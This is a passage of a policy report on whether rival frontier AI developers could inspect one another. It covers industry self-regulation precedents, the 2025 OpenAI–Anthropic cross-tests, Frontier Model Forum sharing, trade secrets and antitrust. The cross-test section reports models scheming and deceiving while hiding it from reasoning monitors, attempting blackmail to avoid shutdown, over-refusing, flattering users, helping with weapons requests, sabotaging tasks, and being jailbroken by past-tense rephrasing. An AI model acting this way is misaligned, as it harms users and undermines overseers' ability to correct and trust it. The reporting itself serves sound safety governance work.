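*A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality* (O'Connor et al., 1996) measured the results for all 23 heart surgeons in the three states. In the 6,488 bypass operations after the programme began, 74 fewer patients died than expected, which is 24 percent below the expected number. That implies roughly 234 deaths instead of 308.

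The expected figure allowed for how ill the patients were, but the study had no comparison group of hospitals outside the programme. Heart surgery was getting safer elsewhere too. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) studied neighbouring Massachusetts, which did not report results statewide. Risk-adjusted deaths there fell by 35 percent between 1990 and 1992, and the fall since 1990 had reached 42 percent by 1994. Ghali and colleagues judged this comparable to the fall in northern New England, and deaths among older patients followed a broadly similar course nationally.

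Much of the improvement might therefore have happened without the group. The timing is some evidence that the group helped, since Iribarne and colleagues, who belong to it, say that deaths began to fall within six months. But they cannot tell which of the early measures made the difference, so the visits may have contributed a lot or very little. From 2012 to 2017, the death rate at five of the group's hospitals was 1.8 percent, about the same as the national rate.

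The hospitals may also not have competed much at the time. Most were far apart, in three thinly populated states, so a surgeon who taught a visitor something probably lost few patients as a result. Mark Chassin, a former New York State health commissioner quoted by Sipkoff, put the chance of the method working in New York at "about as close to zero as you can get", citing the number of hospitals, the egos and the competition.

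Some rivalry developed later. Around 2003, a hospital in Lewiston, Maine, was preparing to open its own heart institute and to keep out doctors who worked for competing institutions. *Hospital hardball*, in Medical Economics, reports that local cardiologists had long sent their patients to Portland, 40 miles away. Sipkoff's list of members from about that time includes both the Lewiston hospital and Maine Medical Center in Portland. The group evidently could survive a local fight over heart patients, but the improvement that made it famous had come a decade earlier.

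### Conditions for success

The table sets these programmes beside INPO's, the most successful of the four.

| Programme | Who checked | Penalties | Power behind it | Competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its own staff and staff from other plants | Bad scores, dearer insurance, suspension | A regulator that can shut plants | Weak at first, stronger since the late 1990s | Much safer plants, though INPO's share of the credit is uncertain |
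| Responsible Care before outside certification | Each company checked itself | Expulsion, never used | None built into the programme | Direct in many products | Members improved no faster than others |
| Audits of the Big Five | A competitor chosen by the firm | Public criticism, corrective action, expulsion | An oversight board without control of its own funds, and the SEC | Direct | No adverse reports in 25 years |
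| Heart surgery in northern New England | Visiting teams, plus shared data on deaths | None | None, though the government had published death rates | Mostly weak | Deaths fell, as they did elsewhere |

King and Lenox conclude from Responsible Care that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, preferably imposed by well-informed outsiders, though they stress that it is a single case. The surgeons managed without penalties, but they measured patient survival, which is hard to misrepresent, and checked their records against hospital bills every two years. There is no comparable measure of how close an AI developer has come to a disaster, so an AI scheme would depend more on inspectors' judgement and their willingness to give bad news.

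The auditors had penalties and used them on small firms, but frontier AI has almost no small firms. Expelling one member from a scheme of five or six would leave a large part of the industry outside it, and every member would know that.

Peer inspection also needs an outside authority that can do more than observe. SEC staff examined files on 90 peer reviews from the 2000–2001 round, and the largest accounting firms still received good reports. The auditors' oversight board could not get documents from the firms that funded it. INPO, which inspects US nuclear plants, could report an uncooperative company's breaches to a regulator with the power to close its plant. An AI inspection body would first need independent funding and a right to see records.

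Critics complained that the auditors were too lenient with one another, not too hostile, even though they competed closely. AI developers would have similar reasons to be lenient, since each inspector's employer would be inspected in turn, and a scandal at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them.

These programmes are much less informative about trade secrets, because members mostly did not compete on what they showed one another. Chemical companies swapped advice on waste and emergencies. Auditors did not win a competitor's clients by reading its working papers, and the surgeons published what they had learned, in books that anyone could obtain. AI developers, however, would be showing one another much of what they compete on.

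## What have rival AI developers let each other see so far?

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and on 27 August they published the results. This is the closest frontier developers are known to have come to peer monitoring. Most of their other contact on safety consists of warnings about flaws and outside threats, which six companies share through the Frontier Model Forum.

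### The tests of summer 2025

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, and the Claude models can do either.

Customers could already use all six models. The testers used them through an API, which lets outside programmers send text to a model and get its replies. They therefore tested the GPT models themselves rather than ChatGPT, the product built on them. Each company also relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI did not list these safeguards, but a typical example is a filter that blocks a dangerous request before it reaches the model.

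Each company saw the other's public outputs and a little of what safeguards normally hide. Neither saw the other's unreleased models, internal test records, incident logs or security measures.

Each side used tests it already had and changed them as little as possible. This saved work, but it means readers cannot directly compare the two reports, as heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* pointed out.

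### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI first tested whether the models put their developer's instructions above a user's. In one test, the model's hidden instructions contained a password, and the testers tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores.

The Claude models also did best at keeping to an instruction when a user pressed them over several messages to break it. But OpenAI's testers had found those messages by probing OpenAI's own models and then replayed them to Claude, so they may have missed weaknesses in Claude.

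The next tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for roughly 1,200 attempts per model. The Claude models resisted most attempts, but putting a question in the past tense sometimes worked. For example, both models described tactics for promoting racism when asked what had worked in the past.

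Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini under automatic grading. OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide a dislike of certain tenants, and the grading program marked Opus 4 as failing because it replied with a list of lawful, neutral criteria for choosing tenants. Peer review depends on good faith in many small decisions like the one to explain these scores, which favoured OpenAI's own models. Few outsiders would have noticed if OpenAI had left them unexplained.

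A third group of tests measured how often the models made up facts when they could not search the web. The Claude models rarely did, but in some tests they achieved this by refusing to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. When the questions were about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made up more. Whether refusing is worse than guessing depends on what the model is for, so a company grading a competitor could present either as the fault, though OpenAI criticised both.

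The last tests measured scheming, which here includes lying, cheating and doing badly on purpose. OpenAI had designed 13 simulated tasks with Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. In one, the model can get a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on schemed more.

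OpenAI's researchers also compared the models' written reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so openly, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even when it went on to deceive. This difference matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, and researchers who know a different model well are in a good position to notice it.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

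Anthropic looked for the most worrying things the models would do given the chance. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's report, describes three methods. Agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Researchers also wrote fictional scenarios by hand, in which a model might decide to blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a patient medical care. An automated investigator examined each model in 50 sessions of about 100 turns each.

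The most serious finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with harmful tasks, including making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. According to the summary, they often complied with a direct request, but heise online reported that the testers had to repeat themselves and offer flimsy excuses, such as claiming to be researching how to prevent harm.

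Anthropic rated o3 as better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. The main complaint was that o3 refused too much, wrongly turning down about 4 percent of requests in extreme test cases, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4.

Every model sometimes told users what they wanted to hear, which in the worst cases meant agreeing with a simulated user's delusions. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Every model would also attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong reason.

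In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, mostly because they were generally better at long tasks. Anthropic was not acutely worried that any of the models would cause a disaster through sabotage or loss of control. It was somewhat worried about misuse and flattery in all of them except o3.

### How much could the tests check?

OpenAI and Anthropic both said their scenarios were artificial. OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions, because it had designed its tests to be difficult and knew its own models better than Anthropic's. Some models' reasoning included suspicions that they were being tested, which may have improved their behavior.

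Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, which could have biased them. It also did not connect the models to its tests in the way OpenAI recommended, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's API further limited what Anthropic could examine, because some tests required the tester to write the beginning of the model's reply, and the API does not let outsiders do this.

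There is little sign that OpenAI and Anthropic went easy on each other the way the largest audit firms appear to have. Anthropic reported, for example, that OpenAI's models would help plan terrorist attacks. There is also little sign of unfair criticism, since each company published results in which the other's models beat its own.

But the findings did the companies little harm. The models were already on the market, so a bad result could not delay their release. OpenAI answered some of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to GPT-5, which it had launched earlier that month. Both companies presented the exercise as a way to help businesses choose a model, according to VentureBeat, so it also served as publicity.

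The bigger limitation is that the exercise tested only the companies' models. It could not show whether OpenAI runs the tests it promises in its safety framework, whether Anthropic protects its model weights as well as it says, or how either company uses its models internally.

The testing between OpenAI and Anthropic was more useful as a way to learn. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had tested situations OpenAI would not normally have covered, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic said, as quoted by heise online, that OpenAI's findings had taught it about its own models' limitations and that testing OpenAI's models had improved its tools. The surgeons of northern New England described their hospital visits in much the same way.

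Each company also exposed its private tests to the other. To test Claude, OpenAI had to send its questions to Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic had to send its own questions to OpenAI's. Either company could in principle have studied these tests and trained its next model to pass them. Neither has accused the other of this, but a permanent scheme would need a rule against it.

In a separate dispute that summer, Anthropic briefly cut off OpenAI's access to its API. Anthropic said OpenAI had broken its terms of service during the testing of GPT-5, and the decision was unrelated to the safety tests, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI and Anthropic Cross-Evaluate AI Models for Safety, Alignment, and Misuse Resistance*. Even so, a monitor that has access to a model only as a customer can lose it in a commercial dispute, whereas nuclear operators cannot so easily shut out INPO's inspectors.

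### The deal that fell through

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had almost agreed to test each other's AI. The near-agreement came before a series of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology increased fears about its safety. Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies got as far as drawing up contracts, then dropped the idea for reasons that remain unknown.

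Ehsan suggests some possible reasons. One is that a company's lawyers would see an immediate commercial cost in showing a rival where its model breaks, while the safety benefit would be spread across everyone. Another is that the tests could create evidence for a liability claim. If a competitor warns in writing that a model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, the warning can be used against the company in any later lawsuit.

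These are guesses about one abandoned deal, but the point about liability is serious. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has used it to argue for peer testing, saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Musk is probably right that a written warning would be hard to ignore, but a company might refuse to let anyone write one for the same reason. AI developers would probably want to keep inspection reports out of lawsuits, as INPO's members do, before they agreed to inspections with real consequences.

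Interest in having rival developers test one another's models grew during 2026. In July, Musk proposed that leading developers review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. He suggested starting with a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

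OpenAI then announced wider cooperation. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. In the remarks reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane compared companies helping each other to the airline industry but did not mention inspections. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind immediately commented.

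Developers can also test a competitor's released models without a joint programme if the competitor's terms of service allow it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code and helped with fraud. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic. They had reported the year before that models from across the industry, including Claude, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down.

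This kind of research is a modest form of peer monitoring, and a rival cannot easily stop it by withdrawing from a deal. But researchers can study only what customers can access, and usually only after a model is released. Musk's proposal would go further by letting reviewers see a model while its developer could still hold it back.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

The Forum provides the only standing arrangement of this kind. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out what it covers:

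- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who might be responsible and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

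Members have reason to want to know about one another's jailbreaks, because the same one can work on several companies' models. In OpenAI's tests, the past-tense jailbreak sometimes worked on the Claude models and worked more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a competitor can fix its own model before anyone uses the jailbreak against it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad ends. It said its legal and technical arrangements protected members' intellectual property and complied with antitrust law.

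The update contains no figures. Readers cannot tell how often members share anything, which companies contribute most or whether one of them has concealed a serious flaw. There are good reasons to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but the Forum could publish the number of reports, or how quickly members fixed the problems, without helping an attacker. The evidence that the agreement works comes from the organisation that runs it.

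Neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer belongs to the Forum. Musk's proposed calls would partly duplicate a channel that six of SpaceXAI's competitors already have. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

### Can one member check another?

Sharing among Forum members is voluntary, and nothing the Forum has published gives one member the right to ask another for records, test its unreleased models or visit its offices. The agreement also leaves out most of what a peer inspector would want to know, such as whether a company followed its safety framework or how it supervises the models its own staff use.

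Members could still learn something about one another incidentally. If one company shares a jailbreak, the others can try it on that company's public model a month later to see whether the company has fixed the problem. A company with models as powerful as everyone else's might also attract suspicion if it never reports a dangerous capability. These checks are weak, and members would have to make them on their own initiative.

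INPO's inspectors could tell that Davis-Besse had under-reported its equipment failures because they were on site with access to the plant's own records. Nobody inspects Forum members this way, so if one left out its most embarrassing incidents, the other five would probably learn of them only from a leak or an accident.

An information-sharing agreement could put some pressure on companies even without inspectors. Kolt and colleagues proposed a contributors-only rule, which would discourage companies from taking information without sharing any, though they could still send only trivial reports. The Forum has not said whether it has a similar rule.

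### Distillation and antitrust caution

In 2026, developers became particularly concerned about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. It has many legitimate uses, and companies often do it with their own models. But a competitor can send a developer's model huge numbers of questions, against the terms of service, and use the answers to build a copy that has the model's abilities but lacks its safeguards.

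Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publicly described the threat of distillation in February 2026, in documents cited in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June that distillation made every other threat from AI-assisted hacking worse. Foreign rivals could use it to catch up, and criminals could use the copied models if someone released them openly.

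Developers have a strong reason to cooperate against distillation, because it costs them money and creates danger. Someone copying several models may use similar methods on each, so a company that detects an attempt could tell the others what to look for. But such a warning might identify customers or reveal how the company detects misuse, and competitors need to be careful about acting together against a customer.

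Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The testimony suggests that companies are unsure how much they may share. However, Meserole did not say that lawyers had stopped any exchange, so the testimony does not show how much antitrust caution has held the companies back.

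Lehane sounded more confident in September, when OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. The two positions are compatible, because companies may feel free to discuss safety in general and still hesitate to swap details about particular customers.

Meserole also wanted to know when the government might have to publish information that companies give it voluntarily. The D.C. Circuit settled the same question for INPO's reports in 1992.

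Even a full exchange of information about distillation would involve very little peer monitoring. The companies would watch for outsiders who copy their models. They would learn about one another's defences along the way, but wouldn't check whether those defences were good enough.

### Two agreements from late 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised, without setting deadlines, to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

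The alerts could fill a gap in the Forum's agreement, which mostly covers flaws and threats rather than accidents inside a company. But each company would still report its own accidents. Without a deadline or a common definition of a serious incident, it could wait until it had fixed the problem or decide that the accident was not serious enough to report.

The other agreement concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in it and told the US government. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

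Two fierce competitors publicly agreed here on how to handle a dangerous discovery, though neither had to. But it was the government they informed, and the public has only their word that they restricted access. A peer inspector could check this by reviewing the access records and trying to open the files from an ordinary employee's account.

Almost everything rival developers have done together so far is information sharing. The 2025 tests were real monitoring, but of products already on sale, and the companies did not make them a regular programme. Each company could let its competitor test a released model because it had already decided to let the public use it. The tests avoided the hardest problem, which is that inspecting an unreleased model, or the systems that protect it, would show a competitor things the company has so far kept from everyone.

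## What trade secrets would an inspection expose?

Much of what a peer inspector would need to see is probably a trade secret. A developer could show it to a competitor under a confidentiality agreement and keep its legal rights, but the inspector would still remember it. If the inspector's employer later used the secret, the developer would struggle to prove it.

### What counts as a trade secret

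Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, American companies can sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. The definition in the US Code covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods, designs and computer code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means.

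Before 2016, the federal definition of a trade secret referred to what "the public" knew. Congress replaced those words with a reference to people who could profit from the information, which matters in a field with so few competitors. If every frontier developer knows how to keep a very large training run from failing halfway, none of them can claim the method as its own secret, even though the public does not know it.

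The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* sets a similar test. Information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to the directive's introduction, information has commercial value if losing it would harm a company's scientific potential, strategic position or ability to compete. An unreleased model's test scores and detailed logs of how staff use it would probably qualify under either law.

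### What a confidentiality agreement can and cannot do

A developer that showed its records to a competitor without conditions could lose trade secret protection for them. If the inspector first signs a confidentiality agreement, the records can remain a trade secret, because the agreement is one of the reasonable measures the law requires to keep them secret. Anyone who then uses the secret without permission breaks the law if they know that they had a duty to protect it, or that it came from someone who did. If an inspector told colleagues about a rival's training method and they adopted it, the rival could sue their company too. A court could order the company to stop using the method and pay damages, and could triple the damages if the theft was wilful and malicious.

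The European Union's directive also covers inspections that the law requires. It gives the example of statutory audits, in which the auditor acquires secrets lawfully but must still respect any duty of confidentiality.

These rules work best against deliberate copying. Suppose an inspector learns that a competitor spent four months on a training technique before abandoning it, and the inspector's colleagues later propose the same technique. Advising against it would use the competitor's secret, but if the inspector says nothing, their own company could waste four months too. The colleagues may still guess something from the inspector's silence, because they know where the inspector has been and can see a lack of enthusiasm.

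Memorising a secret rather than copying it is no defence. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, as distinct from the employee's personal skills. An engineer who returns from an inspection with a better sense of which experiments are worth trying has learned something between a memorised fact and a personal skill.

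A developer would also find it hard to keep a former inspector away from competing work. American courts can restrict a person's new job only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, and "not merely on the information the person knows". Some states let a court presume that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use what they learned in the old job. Trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, does not allow this presumption. Companies would have to agree on limits to an inspector's later work before the inspection, as they do when they set up walled-off groups called clean teams.

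### xAI and Apple against OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued OpenAI in September 2025 after eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession. It accused two of the engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code before leaving. The secrets xAI claimed ranged from the code of its Grok chatbot to the cabling in its data centres. They also included its methods of training Grok to behave safely and its confidential performance figures, both of which a safety inspector would want to see.

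Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026). xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, which Lin dismissed permanently on 15 June. She held that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had withdrawn its job offer to Li and says it never acquired any of xAI's secrets. In June xAI was still suing Li, who denies wrongdoing.

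The case ended before the court had to decide how to prove that a stolen secret had gone into an AI model. In other industries the signs of theft are often visible, such as when a competitor's software has the same unusual bugs. Tishler describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued a competitor founded by its former chief executive. An expert testified that the competitor could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks it took, and the court found this persuasive enough to issue an injunction.

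That argument is harder to make about frontier AI, because every developer's models improve quickly and often, and even the people who build a model cannot fully explain how particular inputs produced its abilities. If a competitor's model improved sharply three months after the competitor's engineer visited a developer, the developer might suspect a leak but have no evidence of one. Confidentiality agreements are less of a deterrent when the people who sign them are unlikely to be caught breaking them.

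The other major case, *Apple v. Liu*, is about hardware. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of extracting secrets about products, manufacturing and suppliers from former Apple employees, which OpenAI denies. On 14 October the judge, Edward Davila, said the court was "highly likely" to bar those employees from using Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Later in October, Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its recruitment and its employees' devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

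OpenAI, for its part, alleges that someone who left Apple for OpenAI and later returned sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it has found no evidence of this. The two companies ended up in court even though they were business partners. Like the person OpenAI accuses, a peer inspector would go to a competitor and come back, so any inspection could lead to a similar accusation, true or not.

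Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said AI companies increasingly bring trade secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other ways to protect their technology. A company that relies on these suits has a further reason to refuse inspections. If it let competitors inspect its work, a company it later sued could argue that it had not taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. A strict confidentiality agreement would be a good response, but the company's lawyers might prefer to avoid the dispute.

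### Two weeks inside a competitor

An engineer from one developer might spend two weeks inspecting another, a month before the host releases a new model. The engineer would have to check whether the host tested the model for dangerous capabilities as it promised in its safety framework, whether its staff have used the model safely inside the company, and whether the weights are hard to steal.

| What the engineer sees | What it reveals | Could the developer withhold it? |
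|---|---|---|
| Test questions and scoring rules | How the developer measures skill in areas such as biology and hacking | Partly. The engineer could choose a sample to read |
| The new model's scores | How good the model is, before customers know | Partly. A pass or fail might do if the engineer could rerun some tests |
| The model's answers and reasoning | How it approaches difficult problems, which a competitor could imitate | Partly. The engineer could read a random sample on site |
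| The tools, prompts and computing time used in the tests | How to get the best work out of the model | No. Poorly run tests can make a dangerous model look harmless |
| Logs of internal use | Which research projects staff give the model, and how much it does alone | Project names and code, mostly. Approvals and the model's actions, no |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, and perhaps who is liable | No, though names could come out |
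| Records of computing use | The size and timing of the next training run | Mostly, unless the engineer has to rule out a hidden model |
| Access controls and results of past break-in tests | Who can reach the weights, and where the defences are weak | Partly. The engineer could test the defences without taking away a plan of them |
| Training methods, training data and weights | How to build the model | Yes, for this review |

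The developer could therefore withhold its most valuable secrets, the training methods and weights, but it would find it much harder to withhold the details of how it ran its tests. Suppose it reports that the model completed 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, well below the 50 percent at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. The engineer then discovers that the model had ten minutes for each task and no tool for running its own code. With an hour and the right tool, it might have completed 60 percent. Nobody could find this mistake without knowing the details of the test set-up, but the set-up that corrects it would also make the model a better programming assistant.

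A developer that chooses which logs to show can leave out its riskiest project and call it commercially sensitive. If the engineer instead chooses at random from a complete list, hiding a project is harder, but the list itself reveals how many projects the developer has and roughly how big they are.

### Why safety information is also capability information

A dangerous capability is usually a useful one that can be misused. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help the bank fix them or help a criminal break in. The hacking score an inspector uses to judge how dangerous the model is would therefore also show a competitor how well it will sell to security companies. Biology tests are similar, because help with a failed laboratory experiment is useful for making both weapons and vaccines.

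Monitoring logs raise the same problem. The records that show whether staff supervise the model properly also show which research tasks the company has handed over to AI, how often the model succeeds and where staff still have to step in. A competitor deciding how to organise its own research would find this useful even without seeing any code.

Timing makes the conflict worse. Test results are most useful for safety before release, when the developer can still hold the model back. They are also worth most to a competitor then, because once the model is on sale, anyone can measure much of what it can do.

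An inspector could avoid seeing most of these secrets by checking only procedure. The developer could show that it set its danger thresholds before running the tests, that the right people signed the results, and that someone followed up each incident. This would catch a company that skipped its tests altogether but would miss tests that were too easy, just as Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen's controls could easily miss a bad audit.

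### Inspectors as a security risk

With secrets about security, the main danger is theft by a foreign intelligence agency or a criminal group, rather than use by a competitor. Someone could hack an inspector's laptop even if the inspector is honest.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who see the material. Suppose, for illustration, that each outsider independently has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking it. With 20 outsiders, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 9.5 percent. A scheme in which five developers inspected one another could easily involve that many outsiders at each company.

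The inspection report is itself a risk, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would give an attacker much of what they need to break in. An organisation that held such lists for every leading developer would be an obvious target. Trade secret law would be little help, since a court can order a competitor to stop using a secret and pay compensation, but it cannot recover weights from a spy who has already copied them.

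On the other hand, the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes them down. A thief might have found the ones at Anthropic before Rein did. An inspection makes the company safer if the repairs it leads to remove more risk than the inspectors add. That is more likely if the inspectors work on the developer's premises and computers, take no copies, and report serious flaws at once so that the company can fix them before anyone writes a full report.

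Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, outline three ways to enforce security standards on AI developers. Only the strictest, run by the government, includes in-person inspections and independent government attempts to break in. The version run by industry would rely on incident reports, automated scans and periodic audits by an outside assessor, so competitors would not need to see one another's defences. Both versions include publicly naming companies that fail to comply. The threat of being named would put pressure on careless developers, but naming them too soon would show thieves which companies to target first.

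### Are the secrets worth protecting?

Some people doubt that inspections would reveal much that competitors could not already learn by hiring each other's employees and reading published papers. The lawsuits support the point about hiring. Eight people moved from xAI to OpenAI within a few months, hundreds have moved from Apple to OpenAI, and Judge Lin's ruling leaves employers free to ask candidates about their past work, so general know-how clearly spreads fast.

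An inspection could reveal more than a developer's papers, which often leave out the details that matter commercially. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, gave no information about the model's size, training data or training methods, and cited competition as one reason. An inspection could also reveal more than a recruit from a rival company, who knows their old team's work well but lost access to it on their last day there. An inspector might see tests, logs and security together, and a colleague would get an update at the next review.

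Another reply, that AI secrets go out of date within months, is true of test scores. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before Anthropic's 2025 results on OpenAI's older models came out. But a good training method or data-centre design may stay useful for several generations of models, and a company may take years to replace its security systems.

Delaying inspectors' access until secrets are out of date would help with only some parts of an inspection. Inspectors could still use six-month-old logs to check whether staff followed the rules, and by then the logs would reveal less about current research. But test results that old would come too late for anyone to delay the model's release.

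The third reply is that companies can use secrecy to hide poor work. There is some evidence for this in AI. In October 2026, METR judged, partly from examples the public cannot see, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The law professors Camilla Hrdy and John Villasenor, whose work Beck Reed Riden cites, have each warned that not everything a developer keeps confidential about an AI system is legally a trade secret, and that people tend to claim trade secrecy too broadly.

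Trade secret law protects some people who expose wrongdoing. The European Union's trade secrets directive does not protect a secret when someone reveals it in the public interest to expose misconduct or illegal activity. American law lets people report suspected crimes in confidence to officials or a lawyer. But a dangerous-capability test that is too easy may not break any law, so an inspector who found one probably couldn't rely on either rule to make it public.

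Together, these replies are good grounds for asking a developer to justify each thing it withholds. But none of them shows that developers have nothing to lose, so the case for letting a competitor see everything is still weak.

### What developers may black out

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on their new models. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which are exempt from California's public records law.

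Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. They have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries can leave out anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential.

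The main weakness of both systems is that the developer first decides what to hide. Hrdy and Villasenor's warning about excessive claims applies here, because readers cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a valuable method or an embarrassing result. In Europe, an official can at least compare the summary with the original. Under SB 53, the state does not automatically receive the unredacted framework, and the internal-use summaries it does receive may contain little information about the models.

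Some redaction is reasonable, since thieves and competitors can read a public document, not just voters. A peer inspector bound to secrecy could check the redacted passages without publishing them. But neither set of rules gives a competitor the right to read them, so for now an inspector would see only what the developer agreed to show.

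## Does antitrust law stop rivals from inspecting one another?

American antitrust law does not forbid competitors from inspecting one another. An inspection that covers safety and avoids commercial plans would probably be legal, but an agreement to hold back any model that fails it might not be. No court has ruled on an AI inspection scheme, so developers have to judge the risk from cases in other industries.

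### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The ban also applies only to agreements between separate firms, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model because its tests went badly does not break Section 1, even if customers lose out.

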